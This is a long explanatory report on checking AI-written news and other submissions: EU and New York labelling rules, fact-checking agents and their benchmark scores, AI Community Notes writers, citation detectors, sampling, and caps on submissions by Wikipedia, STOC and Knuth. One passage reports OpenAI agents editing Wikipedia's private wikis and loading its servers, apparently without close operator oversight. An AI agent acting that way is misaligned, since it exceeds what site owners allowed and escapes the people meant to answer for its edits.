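A spell-check, an automated review or a quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the substance does not count, and neither does merely having an editorial policy. The Commission gives the example of a site that must label its AI-generated articles because a second AI system reviews and edits them before a person glances over the grammar. The exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *EU AI Act update*, therefore advises clients to review their contracts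 with journalists and distributors.

Another of the Commission's examples, which closely resembles the Elm Street library case, is an AI-generated summary on a newspaper's website of a human-written article about a town council's decision. A newspaper in the EU would have to label the summary unless somebody had reviewed it. A check like the one at Bergens Tidende would probably qualify, because the reporter knows the subject, the editor can reject the text and the Commission sets no minimum time. (Norway is not an EU member, but the Act also covers publishers elsewhere that direct AI-written text at readers in the EU.) A publisher that put out 52 articles a day through one person would find it much harder to show that anyone had fact-checked them.

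The weak point is that nobody can tell from a published article whether an editor spent ten minutes on it or ten seconds. If an article has no label, AI may never have touched it, or AI may have written it and an editor approved it. The Commission lets news organisations rely on their existing editorial processes, which range from a line-by-line check to a quick read. A voluntary code of practice offers another way to demonstrate compliance, according to CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements*. A publisher that thinks a label will put readers off has a reason to say that it reviews everything, and the quickest kind of review is the kind that the Commission says does not count. Authorities would probably need a newsroom's internal records to tell whether its review was enough.

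New York's legislature chose a different exemption in the FAIR News Act, which it passed in June 2026. The governor, Kathy Hochul, had not acted on the bill as of October 1, according to the R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026), which opposes it. She has until December 31 to sign or veto it. Earlier versions would have required human oversight of AI systems, but the final one deals only with labels, according to Ethics and Journalism's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026).

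The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a label on news content that AI has "substantially" created, unless the content is eligible for copyright registration. Eligibility depends on how much of the work a human author contributed, which has little to do with whether anyone checked it. An editor who verified every fact in an AI-written article and found nothing to change would probably still have to label it. Heavy rewriting might remove that requirement, even if the editor introduced a wrong date.

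## The argument for machine checking supervised by people

An editor who has not reported a story herself could leave the slow work of finding evidence to a machine. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Mike Caulfield (2026) describes having an AI agent check 82 photos that were circulating on X. The agent, a language model that carries out a task in many steps by itself, worked overnight, searching the web, opening pages and comparing pictures. At 15 minutes each, the same checks would have taken one person more than 20 hours.

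One X user claimed that a picture showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children, buying the video game San Andreas in 2004. The agent found a 2011 interview that places their first meeting around 2009. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shop's shelves, although the Xbox version was not released until June 2005. Caulfield, who has eight years' experience building automated fact-checkers, thinks even an experienced colleague would have struggled to get as far as the release date. Many of the other checks relied on older fact-checks of the same picture or a similar one. He considers this normal, because most fact-checking repeats earlier work.

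Caulfield expects that by the middle of 2027 every fact-checker will be supervising batches of checks like these. His test is weak evidence for this. All 82 items were photos, so the test doesn't show how well the agent would check a written article. He went through all the results and calls them brilliant, but he doesn't say how many were wrong. He also writes that the output "requires human validation", so he isn't proposing that anyone publish it unread.

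### How an agent checks a written claim

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, describe an agent that they built to check claims in long research reports. Given the claim that the Elm Street library has lost a third of its visitors since 2019, it would work roughly like this:

1. It reads the whole article to find out which library and which years the sentence refers to.
2. It writes several search queries aimed at different documents, such as the library's annual returns and the council's report on the closure.
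3. It opens the documents it finds and summarises each one.
4. It goes back to each document with questions about details that the summary left out, such as whether the branch closed for part of last year.
5. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it searches again until it runs out of budget. Then it gives a verdict and an explanation that refers to the documents.

Older tools skip the fourth step and compare the claim with the snippets a search engine returns. In Huang and colleagues' test, four such tools got between 52.5% and 58.5% of verdicts right. The new agent got 83.4% right with the same underlying model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

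An agent like this can only read what somebody has put online, and it can't phone Dana Ruiz. If no public document mentions the $400,000 saving, the agent can at best report that it found too little evidence, and a person then has to check the claim.

The agent's instructions matter too. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) turned the published guidelines of the news agency AFP's fact-checking team into short files that an agent consults when it plans a search or weighs evidence. One test claim was that Amy Coney Barrett had joked at her Supreme Court confirmation hearing that having seven children prepared her for stupid questions. Without the files, the agent accepted the quotation after finding that Barrett had held up a blank notepad at the hearing. With them, it checked the quotation separately from the notepad, found no source for it and rejected the claim.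 The invented quotations at Fjell-Ljom were errors of the same kind.

The same strictness caused a mistake on another claim, that 52% of Nigeria's population lives in urban areas. The agent was looking for 2020 statistics but found only an estimate of 53.52% for 2022, so it answered that the evidence was insufficient, when the correct label was "supported". Most editors would probably have accepted the figure too. Overall, the files raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model.

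### How often the agents are right

Published scores vary a lot with the kind of claim and where the agent has to look for evidence. *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) adds a test made from posts on X in five languages. Its score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 100 and gives true and false claims equal weight.

| Source | Claims | Evidence | Best model tested | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
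| Chen and colleagues | Claims from 50 fact-checking organisations | A fixed collection of documents | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | Newer claims, some with images | The open web | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 62.9% |
| Singh and colleagues | Claims about politics and finance from X | The open web | Grok 4.3 | 83.8 (macro-F1) |
| Huang and colleagues | Claims in research reports | The open web | GPT-5 | 87.2% |

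These scores are not directly comparable because Chen and colleagues' agent had to choose among four verdicts, including "not enough information", while the systems in the last two rows chose between two. None of the tests includes Gemini 4 Carbon or Claude Fable 5.2, so the best agents of late 2026 may well score higher.

Finding the evidence is the hard part for machines, as it is for people. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) gave several systems evidence that human annotators had selected, instead of what the systems had found, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points. In Singh and colleagues' test, Grok 4.3 scored 53.9 when it answered directly, 71.6 when it reasoned first and 83.8 when it could search the web. But on climate claims from social media, Usmanova and colleagues found that poor search results made language models less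 accurate than they were with no evidence. The system that did best on biomedical claims, with a macro-F1 of 70, fell to 31 on the climate posts, so a newsroom that covers courts and councils can't assume that a score from either field applies to its own stories.

The scores may be too high because some models may have seen the published fact-check of a test claim during training and so partly remember the answer. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) reports that this risk affects a noticeable share of claims even in a test made of recent ones. The scores may also be too low, because the answer keys contain mistakes. When Huang and colleagues examined the cases where their agent disagreed with the key of an older test, the agent's estimated accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. In Singh and colleagues' audit, the key agreed with an independent judgement on 90.3% of claims, so even a perfect checker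 would lose points.

Chatbots do better at a related task, answering questions about the day's news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that the best ones are right about 95% of the time. It also warns that people are more inclined to rely on a system that fails 5% of the time than on one that fails 30%. If so, a better agent needs a supervisor who stays alert through longer runs of correct answers.

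### What happened when experts supervised an agent

Huang and colleagues also tested the supervision. They recruited specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid claims with known answers among the rest, and told the specialists that full pay depended on passing hidden tests. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three successively stronger agents, changing their answers when the agent's case was better. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, and finally 90.9%.

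The first of these rounds is the most informative because the agent was right on only about 73% of the hidden claims. On 22.4% of the claims, the specialists corrected their own mistake after seeing a correct verdict from the agent. On 13.3%, they kept a correct answer when the agent was wrong, and on only 2.8% they abandoned a correct answer after seeing the agent's wrong verdict. The argument for supervised machines depends on the specialists and the agent doing better together than either does alone, and they did. But where the agent was wrong, the final answer was right only about half the time, mostly because the specialist had made a mistake on the same claim.

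Two features of the experiment probably inflate the result. No comparison group rechecked the claims without an agent, so some of the improvement may come from the rechecking itself. The researchers had also planted errors in about five in six of the hidden claims, so somebody who rejected every claim would have scored about 84%. The test therefore shows how well the specialists caught errors but gives little evidence of how often they rejected sound claims.

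The specialists also had an unusual amount of time, since building the whole set of claims took more than 400 hours of expert work. A supervisor in a hurry might read only the agent's explanation, which can also be wrong. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%, even when given the source document. The supervisor therefore has to check the source directly when a verdict matters.

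### AI Note Writers on X

X already publishes machine-written fact-checks on a large scale and lets people decide which ones readers see. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears under the post for everyone only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful. Since September 2025, outsiders have been able to connect AI Note Writers, programs that propose notes as the volunteers do.

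Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who work on the programme at SpaceXAI, explain how a writer gets in. It has to submit 50 trial notes. At least 95% of them must contain links that work, at least 98% must pass a filter for abuse, and enough of them must resemble notes that raters found helpful. After that, its daily quota depends on its hit rate:

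hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) ÷ all notes with a result or enough ratings

A writer with a hit rate of 10% is allowed 50 notes a day, and one with 20% is allowed 500. None of these rules directly tests whether a note is true, so that judgment falls to the raters.

SpaceXAI runs the largest writer, which works in stages. First, a model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research those posts and draft notes, and further models reject weak drafts. One of these compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages, for example to confirm that a photo said to be old matches the one on the cited page. Once a note is up, the program checks its ratings every minute and deletes it if it seems likely to fail.

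In June 2026 this one program wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed to everyone. Even so, only 8% to 11% of the posts it wrote about ended up with a helpful note from it, depending on how urgently users had asked for a note. The program can write any number of notes, but it has to limit its output to what people are willing to rate. A note needs about ten ratings before it can appear, and over half of the undecided notes had fewer. The filters and deletions are there largely to save ratings, and its notes used only 22% of ratings.

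In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all found the AI notes more helpful on average. A smaller share of the AI notes became public (13% against 18%), but most of the human notes on shared posts had gone up first and had more time to collect ratings. The study measured helpfulness rather than accuracy. A note with neutral wording and respectable links may earn good ratings even if it gets a detail wrong, since few raters are likely to contact a source to check. Li and Bakker have previously published with members of X's team.

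Professional fact-checkers are cautious about these programs. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026), in *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, interviewed 29 of them between May and September 2025. Many already used AI to transcribe, summarise and look for earlier fact-checks, and they thought it could help produce more notes, faster. They worried about invented sources, bias and mistakes stated confidently. One said the systems misread local questions because companies develop them in one part of the world and people use them everywhere. Most of the interviews probably took place before X admitted its first AI writer on September 2, so these are expectations based on other tools. The interviewees also have a professional interest in keeping a role for themselves.

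They wanted AI to assist and people to make the final decision. Bozkurt and colleagues draw on the interviews and their own suggestions to sketch a three-level system. AI sorts incoming posts and helps with drafts, volunteers handle simple claims such as an old picture presented as new, and professionals investigate contested or dangerous ones. Nobody has tested the system. Its weak point is the first step. If the AI mistakes a dangerous claim for a simple one, a professional sees it only if a volunteer passes it on.

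### False alarms about citations

Academic publishing uses machines for a narrower task, finding references to papers that don't exist. The detection company GPTZero found fabricated citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted after peer review at the AI conference NeurIPS 2025. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested tools that look for such citations on 2,526 references, some correct and some faulty. The faulty ones include invented papers, and real papers with the wrong authors or a slightly altered title. The tools only had to judge whether each reference was correct, not whether the cited paper supports the sentence that cites it.

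The last column below applies each tool's results to a conference where 2% of references are fake, a rate that Kim and colleagues consider realistic.

| Tool | Fakes caught | Sound references wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 3% |
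| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 4% | 35% |

Database access helped less than one might expect. Without it, GPT-5.1 already flagged 41% of sound references. With it, the model caught more fakes but tended to flag any reference missing from even one database, and every database lacks some real papers. Kim and colleagues got much better results from a two-stage system in which their own rule-based program, bibtex-updater, settles the clear cases and passes only the doubtful ones to a language model. However, they developed the program alongside the test, so they treat its score as an upper limit.

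A paper's age also matters. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1's rate of wrong flags rose from 41% to 76%, apparently because it treated unfamiliar papers as fake. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have more recent training data, did not get worse. Wrongly flagging unfamiliar material would be a serious fault in a newsroom tool, since most news is about events after the model's training ended.

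Most of the models take between 1 and 10 seconds per reference, and the slowest takes about 19. The main burden is the time people spend reviewing the flags. They can't skip this review, because a flag amounts to an accusation that a named author cited something that doesn't exist.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When the base rate, the share of items that contain a fault, is low, even a good tool produces mostly false alarms. If a publisher checks 10,000 references, of which 0.3% are fake, with a tool that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of sound references, the tool will flag about 27 fakes and 499 sound references.

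- Of the 30 fakes, the tool flags 27.
- Of the 9,970 sound references, it flags about 499.
- Of the 526 flags in total, 27 are right, or about 5%.

The tool is still useful. A person who reviewed the 526 flagged references would find 27 of the 30 fakes, while someone who picked 526 at random would find one or two. But the reviewer has to check 18 or 19 sound references properly for every fake one, and an editor who rejected papers because of a flag alone would nearly always be wrong. For half the flags to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only about 0.27% of sound references, and the lowest rate in Kim and colleagues' comparison is 3.7%.

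Fact-checking has the same problem. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares a classifier from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family with the verdicts of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. The classifier recognised 92% of the false and mostly false claims, but only 52% of the true and mostly true ones. Its errors on true claims mattered little there, because about nine in ten of the PolitiFact claims were false. If only 5% of the claims in a newspaper were false, the same classifier would flag about half of all the claims, and only about 9% of its flags would be right. It might do better on ordinary sentences, since PolitiFact tends to examine disputed claims, which are harder to recognise as true than a council tally.

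### Supervising a batch by sampling

Caulfield checked all 82 of his agent's results. Someone responsible for thousands can't check them all, so she might check a random sample. If 10% of the batch is faulty, the chance that 30 randomly chosen items are all sound is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so 30 checks will find at least one fault about 96% of the time.

The sample won't show which of the other items are faulty. In a batch of 1,000 with 100 faulty items, it would contain about three of them, and the other 97 would be among the items nobody checked. The supervisor would know not to publish the batch, but she couldn't repair it without checking the rest. The faults she found may narrow the search. If all three are invented quotations, she can have someone check every quotation in the batch and skip the weather figures.

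If all 30 items in the sample are sound, the supervisor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in ten of the whole batch is faulty. To lower that limit to one in a hundred, she would need about 300 clean checks, which would take the four checkers in the earlier example three days. Sampling is even less likely to find the few errors that a good tool has missed. In the citation example, three fakes remain among some 9,470 unflagged references, and a sample of 30 would have about a 1% chance of including one.

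### Whether the checker shares the writer's errors

Some evidence supports Catalini and colleagues' objection that a checking model shares the writing model's blind spots. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models tend to accept their own wrong answers and those of models in the same family. The more alike two models' answers generally are, the more of each other's mistakes they accept. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 models by Kim et al. (2025), a different group from the one behind HALLMARK. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

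The obvious remedy is a checker from another developer. Song tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 errors planted in them. Two reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The gain may not come from mixing models, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair. GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. A small, cheap model from another developer did no better than Opus reviewing its own work. A newspaper that adds a second model, as VG has done, probably gains from choosing a strong one by a different developer, but it shouldn't expect to catch nearly everything, since even the mixed pair missed more than four errors in ten.

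Better writing models may make the problem harder. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The stronger models' mistakes were harder to detect, and when the writer was strong, an expensive checker was sometimes no more useful than a cheap one. The models in this study are now old, and stronger writers also make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain are likely to be the ones a checker finds plausible.

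In both Song's and Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the checkers had no outside evidence to compare the text with. A fact-checking agent looks things up, and Grok 4.3's higher score with web search suggests that this removes many errors that reasoning alone would leave. Debate between models is another way to expose such errors. Consulting sources helps only if they are independent of the text, though. If the council's press release gave the wrong number of visitors to the library, the writing model and the checking agent could both find that number there, and three local news sites that had copied it would look like confirmation. The instructions that Chen and colleagues took from AFP tell the agent to consider whether its sources are independent of one another, but their tests score only the final verdict, so they don't show how often the agent notices a copy.

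## The argument for limiting what is submitted

SpaceXAI's note-writing program holds back its weaker drafts because volunteers can rate only so many notes. Some people would go further and limit submissions wherever a person has to approve text. They argue that when more text keeps arriving than people can check, approval becomes a formality, and that extra staff and better tools only delay this. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) sets out the argument in detail for patent offices, courts and academic journals.

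### Why review becomes a formality

Naito starts from three premises:

1. A person or an organisation has to answer for errors that get through, so reviewers can't pass their duty on to a machine.
2. Reviewers have limited time, and hiring and training add to it slowly.
3. Anyone may submit, and AI makes submitting cheap, so nothing ties the number of submissions to what reviewers can handle.

Reviewers can do their job properly only while

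number of submissions × time each one needs ≤ reviewer time available.

Naito adds that when the left side becomes larger, as it did for the four checkers in the earlier example, the institution may not notice. Suppose an office gets 100 submissions a week, 10 of them contain a serious error, and reviewers catch 8. The volume then doubles, so reviewers have half as long for each submission and catch 40% of the errors instead of 80%. They still catch 8 errors a week, so the office's records look the same, but they now miss 12 instead of 2.

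Naito cites some evidence for this from research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and on average those patents are less likely to be valid. Other figures support the third premise. Researchers who adopted language models posted between 24% and 89% more preprints, depending on their field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

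Naito then assumes that the work grows by a percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, if at all. Suppose the four checkers, who can check 96 items a day, now receive 48 a day, and that number grows by 30% a year, a rate Naito uses as an example.

| Change made now | Years until more arrives than they can check |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6 |
| 8 checkers | 5.3 |
| 16 checkers | 7.9 |
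| Growth cut to 15% a year | 5.0 |
| Growth cut to 7.5% a year | 9.6 |
| Intake fixed below 96 a day | Never |

Doubling the staff once adds about as much time as halving the growth rate once. But each further doubling of the staff adds only another 2.6 years, while each further halving of the growth rate roughly doubles the time left.

The weakest premise is that capacity grows slowly. Under Naito's equations, the work would never overtake capacity if both grew by 30% a year. Naito assumes that AI tools speed reviewers up by some limited factor, and argues that an unreliable machine checker must itself be checked. That objection would be decisive only if a person had to redo every check. In the DeepFact experiment, specialists who reviewed an agent's evidence became much more accurate without starting each claim from scratch. Nobody has measured how fast capacity grows, but it might grow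 quickly for years if agents keep improving and the law lets an accountable person rely on them for most items.

Naito also limits the argument to fields where errors do severe harm and no mechanical test can determine what is correct. The argument applies poorly to a newspaper's own reporting, because the editor decides how many stories to commission, and better to the opinion page, because anyone can send in a draft.

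### A limit that ignores quality

If an AI system decides which submissions get in, its mistakes re-enter the process, and if people decide, the sorting uses up the time it was supposed to save. Naito therefore proposes counting features of each submission, which for an academic paper could be words, references and figures. The office divides each count by the median for past papers in the field, treats any result below 1 as 1, and multiplies the results together. (A full version would give each count a weight, estimated from records of how long reviews took.) A paper with twice the median on all three counts scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One that is ten times the median length but has few references and figures scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10. An ordinary paper scores 1 and goes straight into the queue.

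Reviewers then work through the queue for a fixed time, say 100 hours a week, and carry over whatever they don't finish. A submission that scores too high, or that exceeds its author's allowance, can still enter the queue, but a person with a verified identity has to spend time waiting for each one. Naito prefers waiting to a fee because a fee high enough to deter a rich company would shut out many other people.

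The limit protects the reviewers' time, but it doesn't stop the queue from growing. If demand rises by 30% a year and capacity stays the same, after five years the office can admit only about 27% of what people want to submit. And because the score doesn't measure quality, an excellent long paper may wait while a poor short one is admitted immediately. Naito accepts this, arguing that overloaded offices already ration review by reading carelessly, and that the right to submit doesn't include a right to an immediate answer. A submission would keep its legal filing date while it waited, which is very important for patents but wouldn't help a newspaper contributor whose article is about this week's council vote.

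### Wikipedia's ban

Wikipedia's page on large language models describes an informal "social contract" under which editors put significant effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. The page says that anyone who uses a model should not add to other volunteers' work.

In August 2025, the English Wikipedia's volunteers adopted a rule that lets an administrator quickly delete an article with clear signs of unreviewed machine writing, such as a chatbot's reply to its user left in the text. Ordinary deletion can involve a week of discussion. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that people who can generate bogus content quickly are a problem unless others can delete it just as quickly.

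A guideline of November 24, 2025, which Willison (2025) quotes, then told editors not to generate new articles from scratch with language models. It did not cover adding AI text to existing articles. On March 20, 2026, volunteers went further, after months in which reports about language models had been overwhelming editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The vote was 44 to 2, according to a company blog, Notabilias' *The draft with nothing behind it* (2026). Under Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", with two exceptions, which Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) reproduces:

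- Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing and accept some of them after a person has reviewed them, provided the model adds no content of its own.
- Editors may use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia.

The Ukrainian Wikipedia adopted a similar ban in May, and it allows machine translation only if the editor knows both languages and checks the result carefully, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026) ("Ukrainian Wikipedia has banned writing articles with AI").

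Rules like these depend on a person reading them and taking responsibility for the edit. TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis* covers a complaint that the agents made edits and put a heavy load on the servers. Private wikis are separate from the public encyclopedia, but the case shows that edits can come from a program whose operator may not be watching.

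Wikipedia also puts the burden of proof on the contributor. Notabilias' *Footnotes that point to nothing* (2026) quotes a rule that anyone who adds or restores text known to come from a language model must show that the text complies with policy. A volunteer can therefore remove a doubtful paragraph without first proving it false. But the rule covers only known AI text, so volunteers may first have to argue about whether a model wrote the paragraph.

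### When the rule hits the wrong person

A ban on AI text limits intake only as well as people can recognise AI text, and it can block human writing that they mistake for AI text. Wikipedia has some protection against such mistakes. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* ("Wikipedia volunteers clean up AI articles and must still check each source after detection"), reports that even a very high detector score is not a valid reason for speedy deletion, because people sometimes write in the same style as a model. Volunteers are supposed to check the editing history and sources and talk to the editor.

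The exception for copyediting makes mistakes more likely. Even good detectors often misclassify machine-polished prose that expresses human ideas, which is roughly what the exception allows. A volunteer can't easily tell permitted polishing from forbidden rewriting from the finished text alone. In *Forums that forbid AI content*, a discussion among people who run online forums, an editor with 16 years on Wikipedia reports being wrongly accused of adding AI text to an article. Complaints to Wikipedia's arbitration committee and to the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site, have failed so far. This is one person's account of a continuing dispute, so we can't infer from it how often such accusations are wrong.

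The ban also excludes accurate AI text. Wiki Education, which helps students and academics contribute to Wikipedia, ran 3,078 new articles from its programmes through Pangram, which flagged 178 of them. In *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, Wiki Education writes that using AI wasn't necessarily a problem if the content was accurate. Supporters of the ban can reply that volunteers have no time to find out which of the 178 are accurate. I think that reply is good for text from strangers, but weaker for text from a long-standing editor who has checked every source.

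Some volunteers have another reason for the ban, which faster checking would not address. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026) links the ban to a wish to keep a "purely human-written corpus".

### Five papers per author

The Symposium on Theory of Computing, or STOC, is a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its organisers chose rules that don't require anyone to spot AI text. They explain in STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, and that a flood of submissions would make meaningful discussion impossible for the 99-member committee. For the 2027 conference:

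- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so that authors stand behind their work and don't send in rushed drafts.
- An author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining each paper.
- Authors and reviewers may all use language models, but they must disclose how.

The video is similar to what Naito recommends, because a named person has to spend time on each paper and can't do the work once for a whole batch. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but if they do, they may reject a paper because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. That could save them hours of reading a proof its authors don't understand, but it could also lead them to reject a paper with a good theorem because the speaker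 was nervous.

The limit of five can hurt people who use no AI. A professor who has written one paper with each of six students can submit only five of them, so one student also loses the chance to submit. According to STOC, authors can email the committee's chair to ask for an exception, but each request takes some of the chair's time.

### Knuth's pause

For more than fifty years, the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, has invited readers to report errors in his books. The first person to find an error in certain books traditionally receives a credit of $2.56, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #7* (2026). Knuth (2026) explains in *Moratorium* that language models have made his readers so productive that reports now arrive much faster than he can read them, and he insists on verifying everything himself. He will not look at any report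 sent after November 25, 2026, until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned. The list of books open to new reports is empty for now.

Knuth took a random sample of recent reports and found that the vast majority repeated errors other readers had already sent in. He doesn't complain that the reports are wrong. This supports Naito's claim that more accurate AI won't necessarily reduce the work, since correct reports also take time to read. It also suggests a milder remedy than a permanent limit. If 90 of every 100 reports were repeats, an up-to-date public list could prevent most of those 90, provided that readers or their AI tools checked it first. Knuth's pause gives him time to prepare such a list.

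Meanwhile, he may miss reports that matter. In *Recent News* (2026), where he also says he is "drowning" in reports, Knuth thanks Soojin Nam for finding a serious bug in SPIDERS, a program he put online around 2001. Nam found it with Claude's help and told him how to fix it. A similar report about one of his books would now have to wait. Readers of a technical book can probably wait a few months for a correction, but a newspaper that stopped reading error reports would leave false claims uncorrected while people were still acting on them.

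### Results so far

STOC submissions roughly doubled despite its limit, from about 800 in each of the previous two years to 1,665 in early November. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. The committee may have fewer than 1,665 papers to review, because any paper without a video by November 16 counts as withdrawn. Without the limit there might have been even more submissions. Two related conferences, SODA and ITCS, grew less, by 50% and 66%, but they differ from STOC in too many ways to show what the limit achieved.

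One likely reason is that a limit of five per author affects only people who would otherwise have submitted six or more. It doesn't limit the number of newcomers, and the organisers worry about authors from outside the field who can now generate papers with AI. Naito lists limits per submitter among the measures that slow growth, but they stop it only if the number of submitters stops growing. A limit on total submissions would work regardless, but STOC would then need a way to choose which papers to leave unread.

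It is too early to say whether the rules improve the reviews or the talks, because authors won't hear the decisions until February 1, 2027. The organisers call the rules experiments. FOCS, another theory conference, hasn't decided on its own changes, and Rabani, Canetti and Servedio (2026) are collecting opinions through *FOCS community survey* until January 4.

Wikipedia volunteers still had plenty to clean up seven months after the ban. 林 describes them checking sources one by one. In an article about the beetle *Estola albosignata*, they found AI-written passages that cited real German and French sources, but the sources didn't fit the text, and the French one was about a different organism. The ban lets volunteers remove text like this more quickly, but somebody still has to find it. There are no good figures on how much less AI-written text people now submit.

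Patent offices have the longest experience with limits, and Naito reports mixed results. When the European Patent Office introduced new fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Where offices charge for claims but effectively not for length, applications have grown longer for two decades. In 2007 the United States Patent and Trademark Office adopted a rule that applicants could file only 25 claims as of right. Opponents challenged it in court, and the office withdrew it in 2009.

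Naito expects AI to make such workarounds easier, because a model can compress or restructure a document to fit almost any limit. In simulations based on assumed figures, the full design delays overload by a median of three years compared with hiring and training alone. If the design's effect on the workload wears off within about six years, most of the simulations show no advantage.

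## What a fact-check costs and who pays for it

The case for limiting submissions depends partly on money. If checking an article costs much more than writing it, a publication that accepts everything will eventually have to stop checking or stop publishing. *VEX-Bench*, from September 2026, puts prices on both sides. It covers 5,880 false or misleading articles from seven language models, on 60 topics in fields such as health, politics and finance, although that total includes requests the models refused. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored each usable article from one to five on:

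- how many specific claims it makes that somebody could prove false
- how much harm it could do if people believed it
- how authoritative its sources look
- how closely it resembles real journalism
- how much work it would take to verify

GPT-5.2 judged only how an article would look to someone deciding what to check. A separate agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then searched the web for evidence.

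### What a machine check costs

The researchers took the cost of writing from the models' bills, and estimated the cost of checking from the length of the agent's transcripts and the number of its searches. These are averages for one article, in US cents:

| Model that wrote the article | Writing | Checking | Checking ÷ writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
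| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 4 |
| All seven models | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12 |

A check costs more because the agent has to read what it finds and each search carries a fee. Searches make up about two thirds of the cost. At the researchers' assumed price of 2.5 cents per search, that works out to between four and five searches for the average check.

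The ratios differ so much because some models write very cheaply. Gemini's articles cost 33 times as much to write as Grok's, while the cost of checking varies by only about 40%. If Grok's price fell by another 90%, its ratio would rise to about 1,700, but the publisher's bill for checking would not change.

Having an agent check the 2,000 articles in the earlier example would cost about $360. Four people could not check that many in a day, but almost any newspaper could afford to have an agent try. So the ratio of 169 is poor evidence that checking can't keep up.

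The price covers the agent's verdict, which may be wrong. The researchers treat these verdicts as signals, not as the truth, and they didn't measure how often a professional would agree with the agent.

### What the agent could not settle

The agent could search only public web pages. The more work an article needed by GPT-5.2's estimate, the more of its claims the agent left without a verdict for lack of evidence. Checking those claims requires an expert or unpublished data.

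Many of the articles attributed invented statements to real institutions. In the articles that models made up from scratch, between 52% and 90% of the named institutions existed, depending on the model, but at most 36% of the named people and 6% of the contact details were real. A search quickly confirms that the Federal Reserve exists. If a search for the quoted official finds nothing, the official may be invented or may just never have appeared online. A call to the press office would settle this faster than more searching.

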